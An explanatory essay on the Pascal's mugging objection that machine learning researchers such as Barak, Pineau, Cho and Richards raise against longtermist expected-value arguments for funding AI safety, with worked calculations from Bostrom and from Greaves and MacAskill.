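# The Pascal's mugging objection to longtermist arguments about AI risk, as raised by machine learning researchers

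## What is Pascal's mugging, and which argument about AI is said to resemble it?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks someone for a little money, promising an enormous reward for paying or threatening an enormous harm for refusing. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But if the person multiplies the size of the reward or harm by the probability that the stranger is honest, the result may exceed the value of the money, and the person then seems bound to pay.

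Some people argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. They hold that even a tiny reduction in this risk, multiplied by all the people who might live in the future, is worth more than almost anything else the same money could buy. Several machine learning researchers have replied that this reasoning resembles Pascal's mugging, because the multiplication can justify anything if the number of future people is big enough. Whether the comparison is fair depends a good deal on the figures used in the thought experiment and in the argument about AI.

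### Expected value and Pascal's wager

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021) gives an everyday example in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. Kayla has a slight cough before her mother's birthday party, which her grandfather will attend. The cough is probably an allergy, but it might be COVID-19. Russell gives no numbers, so suppose that missing the party costs 1 unit of value, that infecting her grandfather would cost 500, and that the chance of infecting him is 1 in 100. Going has an expected loss of 500 × 1/100 = 5 units, while staying home has a certain loss of 1. Kayla should therefore stay home, even though there is a 99 in 100 chance that she would not have infected him.

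Under expected value theory, one option is better than another exactly when its expected value is greater. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) calls this way of ranking options the standard view in decision theory and grants that it is hard to do without in ordinary cases. The difficulties begin when the payoffs become very large.

In the classic instance, Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal asked whether it is rational to believe in God. A believer gains an infinite reward if God exists and gives up only something finite if not. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite reward is infinite, so belief is the rational bet however unlikely God's existence is.

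Pascal's wager depends on an infinite reward, which also creates a problem for it. Tarsney points out that when two options both offer some chance of an infinite reward, and neither risks an infinite loss, their expected values are equal, even if one makes the reward far more likely. Tossing a coin and believing only if it lands heads is then as good a bet as believing outright. One can reasonably conclude that the wager exposes a problem with infinite quantities and not with everyday reasoning about risk, but the mugging can't be explained this way because all its quantities are finite.

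### The mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. He thought Pascal's original wager was easy to answer, because for every god who rewards belief one can imagine another who rewards something else, such as a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven, and the infinite rewards cancel out. The post replaces the god with a stranger who claims to have magic powers from outside the simulated world you live in, and who threatens to use them to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless you hand over five dollars.

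The stranger's number is written with four arrows, a notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows already give a tower of exponents, 3 to the power 3 to the power 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes in it. That number has far more digits than there are atoms in the known universe.

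The choice of number matters because Yudkowsky assumed an ideal reasoner would assign probabilities using Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of Occam's razor. It gives each hypothesis a starting probability that halves with every extra binary digit in the shortest computer program that can express it. A story about magic powers needs a long program, so its probability is extremely low, but the program for 3↑↑↑↑3 is short. A mugger can therefore raise the stake enormously by adding one more arrow, which barely lowers the probability of the story. Yudkowsky illustrates a very low probability with a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still gives, near enough, 3↑↑↑↑3.

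One reader objected in the comments that the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people if paid, so the two possibilities cancel. The post had already answered that unless the two probabilities are exactly equal, the tiny difference between them, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, still outweighs everything else in the calculation. Nothing guarantees that they are equal, and the stranger's words are at least slight evidence that they differ.

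Yudkowsky worried less about people, who would laugh the stranger off, than about machines. An AI that really calculated in this way would have no instinct telling it to stop, and a philosopher could hijack it as a joke. Yudkowsky considered lowering the probability of any hypothesis that needs a great deal of computation to run, but doubted this fix because it would also favour the idea that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop. He would not pay the five dollars, but he could not say which principle justified refusing, and he put the problem to any philosophers reading the post.

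The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the problem with smaller numbers in *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis*. A mugger stops Pascal in an alley but has forgotten his gun, so he offers a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will return tomorrow with a multiple of its contents. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would keep such a promise, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. The wallet holds 10 livres, and Pascal declines because he finds a promise of 20,000 livres much harder to believe than a promise of 100.

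That reply is sound, but the mugger finds a way to avoid it. He claims to come from the "Seventh Dimension" and to be able to grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the probability of these powers at one in a quadrillion. The mugger then asks how likely it is that he has the powers *and* will use them to keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. He has now fixed the probability before hearing the size of the reward, so he can no longer lower it as the reward grows.

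The sums are now easy. Pascal values the 10 livres at one happy day, and counts two happy days as twice as good as one, without limit. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would have an expected value of one day, a fair price for the wallet. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10¹⁸:

10¹⁸ days × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days

The wallet is worth one day to Pascal, so he stands to gain a net 99 days in expectation. He wonders aloud whether the problem lies in the mathematics of infinity, as people have said of his own wager, but the mugger assures him that his powers are strictly finite. The paper ends with Pascal handing over the wallet.

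The obvious reading of Bostrom's dialogue is that Pascal must give up at least one of his commitments, but Bostrom doesn't say which. It could be the assumption that happy days add up without limit, the rule of maximising expected value, or the readiness to name a probability on demand and stick to it. Later critics of the argument about AI have challenged each of these, and they mean rather different things by "mugging".

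### What fanaticism means

Philosophers call the general principle that gets Pascal into trouble "fanaticism", a use of the word that goes back to a 2011 paper of Bostrom's on infinite ethics and to Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation on the far future. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines it as the claim that for any finite value *v*, however large, and any probability *ε* above zero, however small, there is some finite value *V* so large that getting *V* with probability *ε*, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *v* for certain.

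In its technical sense, fanaticism is a thesis about which of two options is better, not a description of temperament as in ordinary speech. A mild and doubtful person can hold it, and a zealot may reject it, since zealots are often quite certain that their efforts will succeed.

Expected value theory leads to fanaticism if there is no ceiling on how valuable an outcome can be. A gamble with probability *ε* of an outcome worth *V* has expected value *ε* × *V*, so it beats a certain value *v* whenever *V* is greater than *v* divided by *ε*. In Bostrom's dialogue, *v* is one happy day and *ε* is 10⁻¹⁶, so a promise of more than 10¹⁶ happy days beats keeping the wallet. Russell distinguishes two ideas behind this result. The first, about value, is that some outcomes are good enough to outweigh any given sacrifice at long odds. The second, about risk, is that a very small chance of such an outcome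 keeps its full proportional weight. A person can avoid fanaticism by denying the first idea and putting a ceiling on value (bounded utility), or by denying the second, for instance by treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero (probability discounting).

Russell also states a negative version of the thesis, in which it is better to accept a certain loss of any size than to run a tiny risk of a sufficiently enormous one. Bostrom's mugger exploits the positive version by making a promise, while Yudkowsky's exploits the negative version by making a threat. Arguments about existential risk can take either form, since lowering the chance of extinction also raises the chance of a long future.

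The problem does not depend on a mugger who may be lying. In Wilkinson's example, Dyson's Wager, a donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One distributes bednets against malaria and will certainly prevent one death with the money. The other funds research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, and the research succeeds, minds running on positronium could live blissful lives without end. The chance that the donation makes the difference might be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Under expected value theory, the donor should fund the research. Wilkinson notes that the same would be true for a finite number of blissful lives, if the number were large enough. Most people find this conclusion hard to accept, though some philosophers, including Wilkinson, think the alternatives are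 worse.

### The argument under attack

Dyson's Wager is invented, but its choice between bednets and the far future is one that donors really face. The case for choosing the far future belongs to longtermism, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, characterise roughly as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The version that has drawn most of the fire relies on a short formula:

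expected lives saved per dollar = (future lives × marginal risk reduction) ÷ cost

"Future lives" is the number of people expected to live if no catastrophe occurs. "Marginal risk reduction" is the amount by which a particular action, person or sum of money lowers the probability of catastrophe.

Bostrom had made a similar argument six years before writing the dialogue. "Astronomical Waste" (2003), whose title refers to the lives that could be lived in space but currently are not, argues that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could hold 10²³ biological humans, and that ensuring humanity survives to settle it matters more than settling it quickly. Bostrom concluded that for utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total well-being, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Russell infers that, on Bostrom's most conservative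 estimate, cutting the risk by one in a million million million million (10⁻²⁴) would be better than directly saving 100,000 lives.

That comparison requires 10²⁹ future lives, because 10²⁹ × 10⁻²⁴ = 10⁵. A population of 10²³, replaced once a century for a hundred million years, gives that total, so the arithmetic is correct given that population. Russell still finds the conclusion troubling, because anyone who chose the risk reduction over saving the 100,000 people would almost certainly have let them die for nothing.

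"Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) contains the most quoted version of the argument. Bostrom starts with a cautious estimate that there could be 10¹⁶ future lives if humanity never leaves the Earth but lasts another billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth 10⁸ lives, a hundred times as much as saving a million people. A much larger estimate, 10⁵² lives, assumes that future minds will run mostly on computers. Even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, Bostrom argues, cutting existential risk by a mere billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would do as much good as saving a billion people a hundred billion times over. The computer scientist Boaz Barak later criticized these figures.

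They do not quite add up. A billionth of a billionth is 10⁻¹⁸, and a percentage point is 10⁻², so the risk reduction is 10⁻²⁰. The formula then gives

10⁵² lives × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

whereas a hundred billion times a billion is 10²⁰. Bostrom's sentence understates the product of its own inputs by a factor of ten billion. A total of 10²⁰ would go with a risk reduction of 10⁻³⁰, which happens to be the order of magnitude that Tarsney uses when discussing the passage.

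The error doesn't weaken Bostrom's case, because it makes the estimate too low. But how little it matters should give a reader pause. In most calculations an error of ten billion would change the conclusion, but here both figures are far larger than the roughly eight billion people now alive. Tarsney compares this reasoning to Pascal's mugging because, taken at face value, it would have us give up enormous good in the present for an astronomical payoff, almost no matter how small the chance of success.

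Bostrom's passage argues that even a reduction in existential risk of only 10⁻²⁰ would be enough. It does not estimate that real efforts achieve so little, and someone who believes they do much better can accept the claim without relying on it. An estimate of what money can do about AI has to come from another source.

### An estimate for AI safety

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill make one such argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). Strong longtermism is the claim that far-future effects matter most in the most important choices we face today. To support it, they compare what money can do for the far future with the best it can reliably do now. Their present-day example is bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, so $100 spent on them saves 0.025 lives.

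Greaves and MacAskill give three estimates of the number of future lives, a main one of 10²⁴, a low one of 10¹⁸ and a restricted one of 10¹⁴. The restricted estimate assumes that humanity stays on Earth, lasts about as long as a typical mammal species and never creates conscious machines. The main estimate itself comes from multiplying small probabilities by huge payoffs. Greaves and MacAskill list scenarios ranging from 10¹⁴ to 10⁴⁵ lives, and observe that the largest scenario given any credence at all tends to determine the expected number. For example, a 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way, which would have room for 10³⁶ lives, adds 10³² to the expected number by itself. They say they sympathise with the worry that the case depends on tiny credences in speculative scenarios, and they include the two lower estimates for that reason.

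Next comes the risk reduction. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe in the coming century at 0.1% or more, where a catastrophe means something at least as bad as extinction. They have two kinds in mind: an AI system that takes power from humans, and a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent. They consider 0.1% highly conservative, since expert judgement, as they report it, tends to fall between 1% and 10%. They also judge that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two gives

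0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, per $1 billion

If the effect is proportional to the money, each $100 buys a ten-millionth of that, or 10⁻¹². On the main estimate of the future, $100 then does as much good as saving 10²⁴ × 10⁻¹² = 10¹² lives, a trillion. On the low estimate the figure is a million lives, and on the restricted estimate it is 100.

One can also run the formula backwards and ask how small the risk reduction could be before bednets became the better buy. With 10²⁴ future lives the break-even point is

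0.025 ÷ 10²⁴ = 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶ per $100

Doing the same for the other two estimates gives the following comparison.

| Expected future lives | Lives saved per $100 on AI safety (Greaves and MacAskill) | Risk reduction per $100 that would equal bednets | How far their estimate of 10⁻¹² exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main) | 1 trillion | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶ | 40 trillion times |
| 10¹⁸ (low) | 1 million | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 40 million times |
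| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | 100 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4,000 times |

A number like 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶ is hard to grasp. If the world spent $100 trillion on AI safety, roughly a year's global economic output, then on the main estimate that spending would match bednets, dollar for dollar, if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by one part in forty trillion. No study could detect or rule out an effect that small. So anyone who accepts 10²⁴ future lives, and thinks the work does any net good worth mentioning, has more or less settled the comparison before looking at any evidence about AI.

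With the restricted estimate, the result depends more on the evidence. Greaves and MacAskill describe a set of inputs on which their argument would fail: 10¹⁴ future lives, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, and $1 billion that removes only 0.001% of that risk. Then $100 saves 0.001 lives, compared with 0.025 if spent on bednets. They consider that combination of beliefs unreasonable. But if the estimate is 10²⁴ future lives and the other inputs stay the same, $100 saves ten million lives.

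On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, $100 spent on detecting the remaining large asteroids saves 0.00003 lives, and $100 spent on preparing for pandemics saves 0.02. Bednets save more than either, though only slightly more than pandemic preparation. Of the three causes, only AI safety beats bednets without assuming a vast future. It also has the least data behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on what AI safety work achieves per dollar.

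### How close is the resemblance?

In both the mugging and the argument about AI, a person is asked to give up a modest and fairly certain good for a small probability of something immense. Pascal would give up a day of happiness, and the donor a fortieth of a life. Expected value theory favours the exchange in both cases because the payoff is large enough to outweigh its low probability. If the person resists that conclusion, a larger payoff can restore it.

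The probabilities differ, however. Pascal gives the mugger 1 chance in 10¹⁶. The risk reduction in Bostrom's 2013 passage is ten thousand times smaller than that, and the one Russell derives from the 2003 paper is a hundred million times smaller. A reader who thinks Pascal is foolish to pay would have good reason to distrust an argument that depended on such figures. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10⁻¹² per $100 is ten thousand times larger than Pascal's credence, and they get it by dividing up a 1-in-100,000 effect of a much larger sum. The objection may therefore have little force against their figure, even if it defeats arguments that rely on the smaller ones.

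The two cases also differ in form. Pascal faces a gamble with two results, a fortune or nothing. But, as a summary of Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* explains, humanity may survive without a donation to reduce existential risk, or perish despite one. The donation only moves a little probability from the bad outcome to the good one.

The main difference is that nobody makes a threat or a promise in the argument about AI. Everything Pascal knows about the Seventh Dimension comes from a man who wants his wallet, and who hears Pascal's probability before picking a reward large enough to outweigh it. A longtermist's figures for the size of the future come from sources such as the lifespan of mammal species and the number of habitable planets, and figures for the danger from AI come from expert opinion and arguments. All of these figures may be badly wrong, and people who want money for AI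 safety may well quote them, but a sceptic can check them.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) is a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue that depends on this difference. The mugger returns with research papers on existential risk instead of magic powers, and bases the new demand on the ten quadrillion people who could live on Earth if humanity does not die out first. Pascal suspects the mugger of making up the papers, but he looks them up online and finds that they are real.

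## How did machine learning researchers raise the objection?

The fullest statement of the objection by a computer scientist is Boaz Barak's blog post *Why I am not a longtermist* (May 2022). Barak, a Harvard theorist who later worked on AI safety, quotes Bostrom, as well as Greaves and MacAskill, but finds their figures unpersuasive. He rejects only longtermism, which he says often goes together with two other beliefs: that an existential catastrophe has a very significant chance of happening within decades or a century, and that AI could be the most serious source of it. He might dispute particular calculations about the nearer danger, but he thinks society prepares too little even for disasters that experts have predicted, and he exempts from his criticism any AI risk that is likely within ten years.

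### Barak's four reasons

Barak first argues that the probabilities are "too small to reason about". Physicists do not report a measurement to three significant digits when their instrument is accurate to one, and he thinks people can estimate the probability of events decades away to within an order of magnitude at best. Bostrom's sentence about one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point therefore makes no sense to him. Barak says that if someone estimated existential risk by pooling the answers of 1,000 experts, what one expert had for breakfast would probably move the result by more than 0.001%. If one expert answers 11% instead of 10%, the average rises by a thousandth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁵, which is 10¹⁵ times larger than the risk reduction in Bostrom's sentence.

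Despite Barak's wording, the problem is a lack of measurement more than the smallness of the numbers. Chemists can work with a few parts in a trillion because they have instruments that detect them. Nobody has an instrument for existential risk, and Barak would replace the numbers with phrases such as "possible" and "can't be ruled out". This is a good argument against trusting the twentieth decimal place of an estimate. It is weaker against the claim that some action lowers the risk, since a driver who couldn't estimate her chance of dying on the road to within a factor of ten can still know that a seat belt reduces it. But she knows this from crash data, and AI safety has nothing comparable.

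Barak also refuses to sacrifice living people to "abstract probabilities". As an example of such a sacrifice, he cites Greaves and MacAskill's figure of a trillion lives per $100 and their advice that individuals fund AI safety ahead of poverty relief. He doubts that anyone can foresee what will matter a hundred years from now, because nuclear war, climate change and AI safety all became worries only within the last century or the last few decades. Even if present choices drastically affect future generations, he expects the effects to depend on those choices chaotically.

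Barak disputes a moral premise here as well as a forecast. Longtermists often argue that a death far in the future is as bad as one today, just as a death far away is as bad as one nearby. Barak replies that we *should* care less about very distant events, particularly ones we cannot observe. His example is that, for all anyone knows, trillions of sentient beings live elsewhere in the universe and our actions somehow affect them. A reader of the post asked whether Barak would then care less about people on Jupiter. The question is fair, because his example depends more on our ignorance of what would help those beings than on their distance from us, and people on Jupiter could tell us by radio what they need.

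His next complaint, that "we cannot improve what we cannot measure", follows from his training. Nobody can observe a probability directly, so people trying to lower one cannot tell whether they are succeeding. Some dangers have a proxy, a measurable quantity that roughly tracks the danger, such as carbon emissions or the number of nuclear warheads. Even a crude proxy can help. Theoretical computer scientists made great progress by studying how slowly an algorithm runs on its worst possible input, although real inputs are rarely so bad, and machine learning researchers have done the same with imperfect benchmarks. But until someone finds a proxy for a remote and improbable catastrophe, Barak does not think people can do anything about it directly. The reader who asked about Jupiter objected that people improve their marriages without measuring them. That is true, but spouses get regular feedback,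 and someone working to prevent extinction may get none. Barak's argument would probably be stronger if he asked for feedback rather than measurement.

Finally, Barak argues that people can reduce long-term dangers only through a series of short-term improvements, and he illustrates this with two extinctions. Most researchers, he says, think that modern humans outcompeted the Neanderthals through better tools and social organisation, so anything that could have saved the Neanderthals would also have improved their lives at the time. His second example is a hypothetical extinction caused by nuclear war fifty years from now. In hindsight, one might conclude that humanity should have stopped the scientific revolution by burning scientists at the stake. Barak can't rule out that this would have produced more total well-being, but he is sure that it could never have happened. People can instead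 use diplomacy and monitoring to reduce nuclear arsenals one warhead at a time.

The nuclear example shows that societies will not make enormous sacrifices to avert a hypothetical disaster, but they may still make small ones. Barak himself recommends seed banks, asteroid monitoring and vaccine research. He advises people who worry about the long term to work mostly on problems whose solutions can be verified soon. They will then have made some progress even if the distant danger turns out to be imaginary.

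Barak mentions Pascal only near the end of the post, to make a point about persuasion. He remarks that Pascal's wager is "not such a winning argument", and that he has never met anyone who converted to a religion "because it had the grisliest version of hell". Making hell grislier raises the stakes, as the mugger does by adding another arrow to his number, and Barak observes that in practice this convinces nobody. He adds that talk of trillions of hypothetical people "only turns people off". He also says that if someone makes a convincing case for "a real chance of near-term total destruction", most people will agree that we should act, and it won't matter whether extinction is twice as bad as the death of half the world or a zillion times as bad.

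### The complaints of 2023

A year later, the argument had spread beyond blogs. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that preventing extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known pioneers of machine learning, signed it. The statement doesn't mention future generations, expected values or infinities, but several researchers objected to it, or to the alarm surrounding it, in terms that recall Pascal.

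Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, was one of the researchers who raised the objection. *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, a newsletter from MIT Technology Review (Heikkilä, 2023), reported what she told journalists at Meta's Paris headquarters in mid-June. Pineau called the conversation about existential risk "unhinged". She said that a rational discussion of risk multiplies the probability of an outcome by its cost, but that people worried about extinction "have essentially put an infinite cost on that outcome", and then "you can't have any rational discussions about any other outcomes". She said this "takes the oxygen out of the room" and leaves little capacity for dealing with the harm that AI does now.

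Pineau described exactly how Pascal's wager works, though she did not mention Pascal. She accepted multiplying a risk's probability by its severity, but disputed one of the numbers people use in that calculation.

Kyunghyun Cho, a New York University professor known for early work on machine translation with neural networks, used nearly the same image that month. In a VentureBeat interview, *Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction fears, challenges hero scientist narrative*, he complained that talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room". Reading the full transcript of a recent US Senate hearing on AI had made him sad. When one senator raised the military use of AI, which is already happening, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had no proposal for regulating it. Nobody discussed how AI could make healthcare fairer.

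The headline makes Cho sound more dismissive than he was. He said that a rogue AI could "of course" be dangerous, and that it would be ridiculous to sign a letter declaring it impossible. He also said that the probabilities and values people assign to future events are always partly subjective, which he called "perfectly fine". But it bothered him that newspapers treated the personal estimates of Hinton and Bengio, his former supervisor, as the findings of "hero scientists". He likewise declined to give his own view of the risk, saying he was only one individual.

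The explicit comparison with Pascal came in July, from three academics in Montreal and a Google vice-president. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) imagine someone asking whether we have a duty to future generations to address extinction by a rogue superintelligence "no matter how unlikely". They call this question an AI version of Pascal's wager, which they say is "designed to end any reasoned debate" because it attaches an infinite loss to something unlikely. Anyone who took the original wager at face value would become a monk and stop caring about family and politics, and taking the AI version the same way would mean wanting to halt all AI research, or even to bomb data centres. Since most AI researchers want neither, Richards and colleagues infer that these researchers at some level consider extinction very unlikely.

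That inference is weak. A researcher may think extinction is quite likely and still oppose bombing, because bombing kills people, might start a war and probably wouldn't stop the research for long. Others who share that view may stay in the field because they think careful people should be in it.

Richards and colleagues also have an argument for the low probability that does not rely on Pascal's mugging. They say one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, by hunting or overconsumption, or by changing the environment. AI could not compete with humans for resources unless someone had first automated mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories, because until then it needs people to keep it running. It could not hunt humans without control of weapons of mass destruction. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build. The researchers call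 each of these steps a checkpoint, where humans would see the danger growing and could intervene. Checkpoints help only if people recognise them in time and are willing to stop there, which depends on institutions as much as on technology. But people can investigate whether those conditions hold, which they cannot do with the mugger's promise.

Three of the four, Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, explained their position further in interviews that September. They encouraged research on extinction risk but objected to the words "global priority". To Richards, those words meant something on the scale of climate change, with every government paying and every researcher obliged to think about it. He would have supported a statement that researchers need to consider extinction.

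The interviews also include a complaint about putting numbers on guesses, which the July essay barely mentions. Richards asked his interviewer to imagine a palaeontologist who wants to know the colour of a long-extinct dinosaur. There is hardly any evidence, so she should say she doesn't know. She could instead poll her colleagues for probabilities and confidence intervals and publish the average. The answer would look more scientific, but the profession would know no more about the dinosaur. Richards thought that people worried about human extinction often do this, and then believe the result because it has numbers in it. Sridhar had similar doubts about surveys that pool researchers' guesses about when very powerful AI will arrive.

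### Rejecting the risk without Pascal

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, is the most prominent researcher to dismiss the danger. At the same Paris gathering as Pineau, he called the idea of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous" (Kahn 2023, *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*), but his reasons, unlike hers, are about engineering. In a message that a reader quotes below Mowshowitz's *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* (2023), he says that AI systems would want to dominate humans only if someone "specifically designed" them to, and that engineers will obviously design them not to. In another message, he says that if nobody finds a good way to make such systems safe, "we won't deploy them".

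LeCun has kept to this line. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a report on one of his talks, he compares the risk with that of flying and thinks major harm is extremely unlikely if engineers build the systems properly. He therefore considers the probability small because of sound engineering, and his argument doesn't involve an enormous payoff. In 2026 he was still attacking the alarm on technical and political grounds. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, an account of his appearance at the VivaTech conference in Paris, he denied that large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, offer any path to human-level intelligence, and compared people who would block AI as dangerous with the authorities who resisted the printing press.

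LeCun came closest to Pineau's point in Time magazine's interview *Yann LeCun*. After weighing the benefits of open technology against its misuse, he said that for people who believe the risks are existential, "the trade-off is not a trade-off". Pineau would say that this is the flaw in their reasoning. LeCun said only that believing the risks are existential was "a big jump to make", since current systems pose no such risk. He did not say what would follow if the jump were justified.

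### Four objections under one name

Four different objections run through these statements, and an answer to one may leave the others standing.

One objection is that the probability is too small to deserve much effort, even if the figure is right. Another is that the figure is invented, so nobody knows whether the real probability is large or small. A third is that an unlimited stake outweighs every other concern. The last is that the reasoning could justify harming living people, because almost any injury looks minor beside trillions of lives.

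| Critic | Objections | View of the danger from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Barak | The number is invented; the reasoning could license harm | Wants action on near-term AI risks |
| Pineau | An infinite cost crowds out other concerns | Calls the existential-risk debate "unhinged"; wants attention on current harms |
| Cho | Talk of extinction crowds out other concerns | Grants that rogue AI could be dangerous |
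| Richards and colleagues | All four, with the invented number mostly in the interviews | Think extinction by rogue AI extremely unlikely, but mass death from flawed or misused AI possible |
| LeCun | None of the four | Thinks that good engineering will make AI safe |

Much of the quarrel between the two camps comes from mixing these up. When a critic calls the case for AI safety Pascalian, a defender replies that the risk of extinction is 10%, which is too high to count as Pascalian. That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks the probability is too small, provided 10% is the relevant figure. In *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* (2026), Thornley argues that it is not, because whether something is a mugging depends on the chance that one's own action makes a difference. To Richards, the same reply repeats the problem, because he was asking where the 10% came from, as were other critics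 such as Vaden Masrani, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

None of the five rejects multiplying probabilities by values in principle. Pineau recommends it, and Richards and colleagues complain, as an expected value theorist could, that the wager neglects probability, although Pascal did include it. These researchers mostly think the formula is sound but that someone has put a wrong number into it, so they are not siding with philosophers who would treat very small probabilities as zero.

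### Does an enormous stake crowd out everything else?

Taken literally, Pineau's complaint does not apply to Bostrom or to Greaves and MacAskill, whose figures for the size of the future are enormous but finite. People worried about extinction also have good reason not to treat its cost as infinite, because doing so would make their own work pointless. A policy that cut the chance of extinction from one in two to one in a billion would still leave the expected cost infinite.

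The argument can also use a much smaller stake than Bostrom's. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety in 2026, although he was less worried about extinction than its founder. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be "over eight million". He counts only people alive today and takes 0.1% to mean a tenth of a percentage point. This is the calculation that Pineau asked for, a probability multiplied by a finite loss, and it can favour other causes. If bednets could go on saving lives at $4,000 each, saving eight million would cost $32 billion, so a safety programme that achieved the same reduction for $50 billion would be a worse use of money.

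Pineau's objection is stronger if the calculation includes future generations. With 10²⁴ expected lives, the same reduction in risk is worth 10²¹ lives, far more than any programme for people alive today could save. The stake is finite, and one can still compare existential risks with each other, but it outweighs malaria or biased software as completely as an infinite stake would. The objection therefore works against the longtermist version of the argument, but not against Gowers's version or the one-sentence statement that started the dispute in 2023.

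Crowding out is also a practical problem, whatever the size of the numbers involved. People who call extinction a priority usually call for action on present harms as well, but Richards and colleagues reject the reply that all of it can be a priority. Governments pass a limited number of laws a year, and researchers and the public have limited attention. As an example, Richards later said that a politician who hears a long list of AI risks will remember only a few. Extinction will certainly be one of them, and it will displace a warning that current models are biased and should not decide who gets a mortgage. The remedies can also conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models might help to prevent an AI that nobody can control, but it could also make the technology less transparent and strengthen monopolies.

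These drawbacks are real, though the July essay predicts them without measuring them. Richards and colleagues concede that some work serves both purposes, such as detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems or keeping AI out of the nuclear chain of command. They also claim that putting extinction first may hinder work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Limited attention alone can't support this claim, because an hour spent on mortgage software is also an hour not spent on extinction. The claim needs their argument about checkpoints, which is that dealing with present problems also heads off the remote one. Someone who doubts that argument will see an ordinary competition for resources, in which every priority, including climate change, displaces something else.

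The September interviewer asked whether, by the same reasoning, governments should deal with the harm climate change does now and leave future emissions alone. Richards and Sridhar said no, because the effects of emissions are well understood and everyone knows that the remedy is to emit less, whereas experts disagree about whether even a pause in AI development would help. Richards compared the state of knowledge about AI with climate science in the 1970s, and said that he would make AI safety a priority if the evidence came to resemble what climate scientists had by about 2000. This is a sensible position, but it implies that AI risk ought to crowd out some other concerns if the evidence for it is strong enough.

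The worry about distraction is much more widespread than the comparison with Pascal. In a philosophical paper on scepticism about AI and extinction, Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) list the researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and the former politician Nick Clegg among those who have raised it in the media. People can share this worry without thinking that the probabilities are tiny.

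### Could the reasoning justify harming people?

Barak fears that calculations with trillions of lives encourage the attitude that the end justifies the means, which "can accept any harm to currently living people". He wants a rule that our actions "first do no harm" to the living, whatever distant future we have in mind.

In Barak's own example, a donor who gives $100 to AI safety instead of bednets fails to help someone, but so does every donor who picks one charity over another. Most people judge this very differently from injuring someone. The reader of Barak's post who brought up Jupiter also pointed out that countries set speed limits instead of banning cars from highways, although they know that some people will die as a result. Barak's principle is too strong as he words it, because if it were always wrong to trade living people against abstract probabilities, allowing cars on highways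 would be wrong too. The comparison doesn't remove his worry, though, because traffic engineers have accident statistics and the people who run the risk also get to drive.

Data centres are the harder case, since bombing them would mean doing harm rather than failing to prevent it. The standard reply is that a view about which outcomes are best does not settle what one may do to bring them about. A person can think the far future overwhelmingly important and still hold that murder is forbidden, just as a doctor who wants to save five patients may not cut up a sixth for the organs. Greaves and MacAskill limit their argument about what people ought to do to cases that involve no serious moral constraint, and giving money to AI safety breaks none.

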